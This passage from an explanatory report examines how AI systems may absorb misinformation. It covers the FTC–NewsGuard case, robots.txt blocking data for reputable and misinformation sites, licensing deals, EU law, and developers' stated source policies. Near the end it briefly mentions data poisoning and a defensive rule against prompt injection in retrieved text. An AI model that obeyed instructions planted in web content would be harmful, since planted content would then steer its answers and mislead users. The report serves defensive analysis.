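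A day after announcing the settlements, the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying it no longer needed them. The limits on the advertising agencies remain, although some reports described the withdrawal as the end of the matter. The settlements stop the agencies from steering advertising according to views about the accuracy of news, unless the advertiser explicitly asks. NewsGuard says this cuts it off from its customers. A trial judge denied a preliminary injunction because, according to a lawyer for NewsGuard, the company hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, reports that appeal judges questioned its lawyer about that harm on 6 October 2026. The courts have not yet decided whether the FTC acted lawfully.

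In a similar case, a judge blocked the FTC's demand for records from Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, after finding that the demand was probably retaliatory. The FTC appealed that decision too (Chen and Moore, 2025, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*).

None of these orders applies to AI developers, but the orders could still affect them. A rating company that loses its advertising business has less money to rate sites. If AI companies agreed on a shared exclusion list, they might face the same charge of collusion as the agencies. A developer that chose its sources independently would probably be less likely to face that charge.

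### Which websites turn AI crawlers away

Publishers that want to keep AI systems out can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors, or *crawlers*, not to collect certain pages, but compliance is voluntary. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, looking for rules about 63 AI crawlers. They also sent requests under the names of two of Anthropic's crawlers to see which sites blocked them.

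| | Reputable | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a working homepage | 3,299 | 672 |
| Sites with a valid robots.txt file | 3,179 | 493 |
| Of those, asked at least one AI crawler to stay away completely | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Refused requests from "ClaudeBot" | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Refused requests from both Anthropic crawlers | 16.9% | 9.8% |

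The gap in the third row has grown. In September 2023, just after OpenAI announced its training crawler, GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler. The share was 50% four months later and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%.

A rough calculation shows what this could do to the mix of sources. In May 2025, 52.5% of the reputable sites' files excluded GPTBot, compared with 4.8% of the misinformation sites' files. If GPTBot obeyed them all, it could read about

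- reputable sites: 3,299 − 0.525 × 3,179 ≈ 1,630
- misinformation sites: 672 − 0.048 × 493 ≈ 648

Misinformation sites would make up 28% of the readable sites instead of 17%. These figures are shares of sites in the researchers' sample, so they don't measure the share of articles or of the whole web. A developer can filter what it collects, but the filter would then have more bad material to catch and less good material to compare it with.

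Misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot outright about as often as reliable sites did, so they are less open than their robots.txt files suggest. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't check whether crawlers obeyed the files or what ended up in any company's training data. To sort the sites, they needed a rating body, Media Bias/Fact Check, whose labels involve human judgement and mostly cover English-language sources.

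More recent counts cover news publishers but not misinformation sites, so they can't show whether the gap is still growing. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites block at least one training crawler. Most sites in the earlier study were smaller, so this doesn't necessarily mean a rise from 60%. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news industry standards body IPTC, finds that CCBot is the most widely blocked crawler in its sample, at 41.3%.

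Search Engine Journal reports that 71% of the sites in the count Tobitt describes also block at least one crawler that fetches pages when a user asks a question. This is probably the more serious figure for people asking about current events, because blocking retrieval can keep a newspaper out of today's answers.

### Why publishers block, and what licences change

Many publishers block AI companies because they get little in return when AI systems read their work. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new way to set terms for AI access, cites a study in which web users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared above the results, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. But large publishers also appear to lose visitors when they block AI companies, according to *Strategic Response of News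 Publishers to Generative AI* (2025).

Blocking also affects researchers, whom publishers may not have meant to exclude. After OpenAI and Google announced their AI crawler controls in August and September 2023, many news sites also blocked CCBot, according to *Infini-News* (2026), which makes an archive of news articles searchable. CCBot collects pages for Common Crawl, the archive that researchers used to estimate how much of the web AI has written.

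Publishers can use a robots.txt file to refuse access but not to set a price, so those who want payment have to negotiate. Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays for the right to train on a publisher's articles, show them in answers, or both. OpenAI has deals with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, among others, and in 2025 the French company Mistral signed one with the news agency AFP.

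Such deals give a system access to professional reporting that it might otherwise lack. They also make its choice of sources depend partly on its owner's contracts. A chatbot may cite a partner's article because it is available, even when a rival paper has the better story. Large developers can afford many licences, while a small company or a university may have to rely on whatever is free, which includes most propaganda. The local paper that counted the accidents on the official's streets may be too small to get an offer.

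Licences also do little to fill data voids. An AI company could license content from every news agency in the world and still find only the Russian defence ministry's claim about Volnoye.

### Will important information become less open?

Georgiev and Ivanov expect restrictions to spread well beyond news. They think it plausible that strategically important scientific, government and corporate information will not stay fully open once powerful AI systems are widespread. They add that nobody can yet tell how far this will go or how it will happen.

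There is some evidence that the most actively maintained sites are closing to AI crawlers faster than the web as a whole. *terms.txt* cites an audit of web text used for AI training, which found almost no restrictions on AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of the text overall and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

But these are mostly commercial disputes over articles that anyone can still read in a browser or by subscription. They are not evidence that governments or laboratories have begun to hide strategic information from AI. Companies and governments never published most of their sensitive information. Some publicly funded science has become more open. Since July 2025, for example, the US National Institutes of Health has required free access to papers from the research it funds as soon as journals publish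 them.

The prediction looks stronger as a claim about who gets access. A newspaper can close its archive to most AI systems but open it to those whose owners pay. Researchers could test the broader version by counting the scientific and government datasets that owners withdraw or put behind an application form each year, and recording whether the owners give AI as the reason.

### What the law requires

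*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who expected false information to be among the five risks that do the most severe harm over five years. They considered users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks overall, and developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with them. So far, the law gives developers few duties concerning false inputs.

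Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they detect unsuitable sources, and to show this to regulators on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content. In its template for this summary, the European Commission asks large developers to list the top 10% of web domains by amount of text collected, so a network of small propaganda sites might not appear. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and protect their models against cyberattack. None of these rules requires developers to train only on accurate text. The Act names data poisoning in its rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and education, but those rules don't apply yet.

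The EU's AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting copyright, including publishers' refusals to have their text mined. Companies can help show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to obey robots.txt. EU rules therefore push developers away from the many reputable sites that opt out, but do not require them to avoid unreliable sites that allow mining. This is a reasonable way to protect publishers, but it may make the mix of sources less reliable unless developers buy licences.

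The EU's Digital Services Act addresses outputs by requiring search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and public health. These duties apply once the European Commission designates a search engine. It has designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, so the duties extend to their AI features. A separate chatbot that searches the web has the same duties only if it is designated itself.

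EU sanctions forbid broadcasting content from listed Russian outlets such as RT and Sputnik, or helping others to do so. In 2022 the Commission told Google that the ban covered links and short extracts in search results. It is less clear whether a chatbot breaks the ban by paraphrasing an article. An asset freeze, by contrast, forbids giving a listed organisation money but not repeating its claims. A Euronews report that chatbots cite an "EU-sanctioned outlet" therefore doesn't show that the chatbots' owners broke the law.

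Official guidance on data security is voluntary. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, other American agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, which recommends getting data from reliable sources, recording its provenance, and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. Rath, writing in Policy Options, wants firmer rules on sources and urges Canada and its G7 allies to press AI companies to make chatbots list theirs. That would help users who check the sources, but many don't.

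There seems to be no public case of a regulator penalising an AI developer under these rules because its system took in planted falsehoods. In March 2024 the Commission requested information under the Digital Services Act from Bing, Google Search and several social media platforms about how they were managing risks from generative AI, including invented answers. The requests concerned what the systems produced more than the material they took in.

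### What developers say they do

In its published constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, Anthropic tells Claude to be appropriately sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites and leaves it to judge which websites those are. The experiments with research agents suggest that models often fail to apply such scepticism while working on another task.

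OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, gives instructions in web pages and other retrieved text no authority by default. This defends against prompt injection but not against false claims. OpenAI also publishes reports on influence operations whose accounts it has banned, but these mainly cover people using its models to write propaganda rather than its models reading it.

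Google's spam policies prohibit publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or AI wrote them. Google says its AI features in Search draw on its ordinary ranking systems, so a page that loses its ranking should be less likely to be used in an AI answer. This is the most direct of the three approaches to mass-produced propaganda, but it helps least with data voids.

These documents state what the companies intend, but they don't report how often manipulated sources get through.
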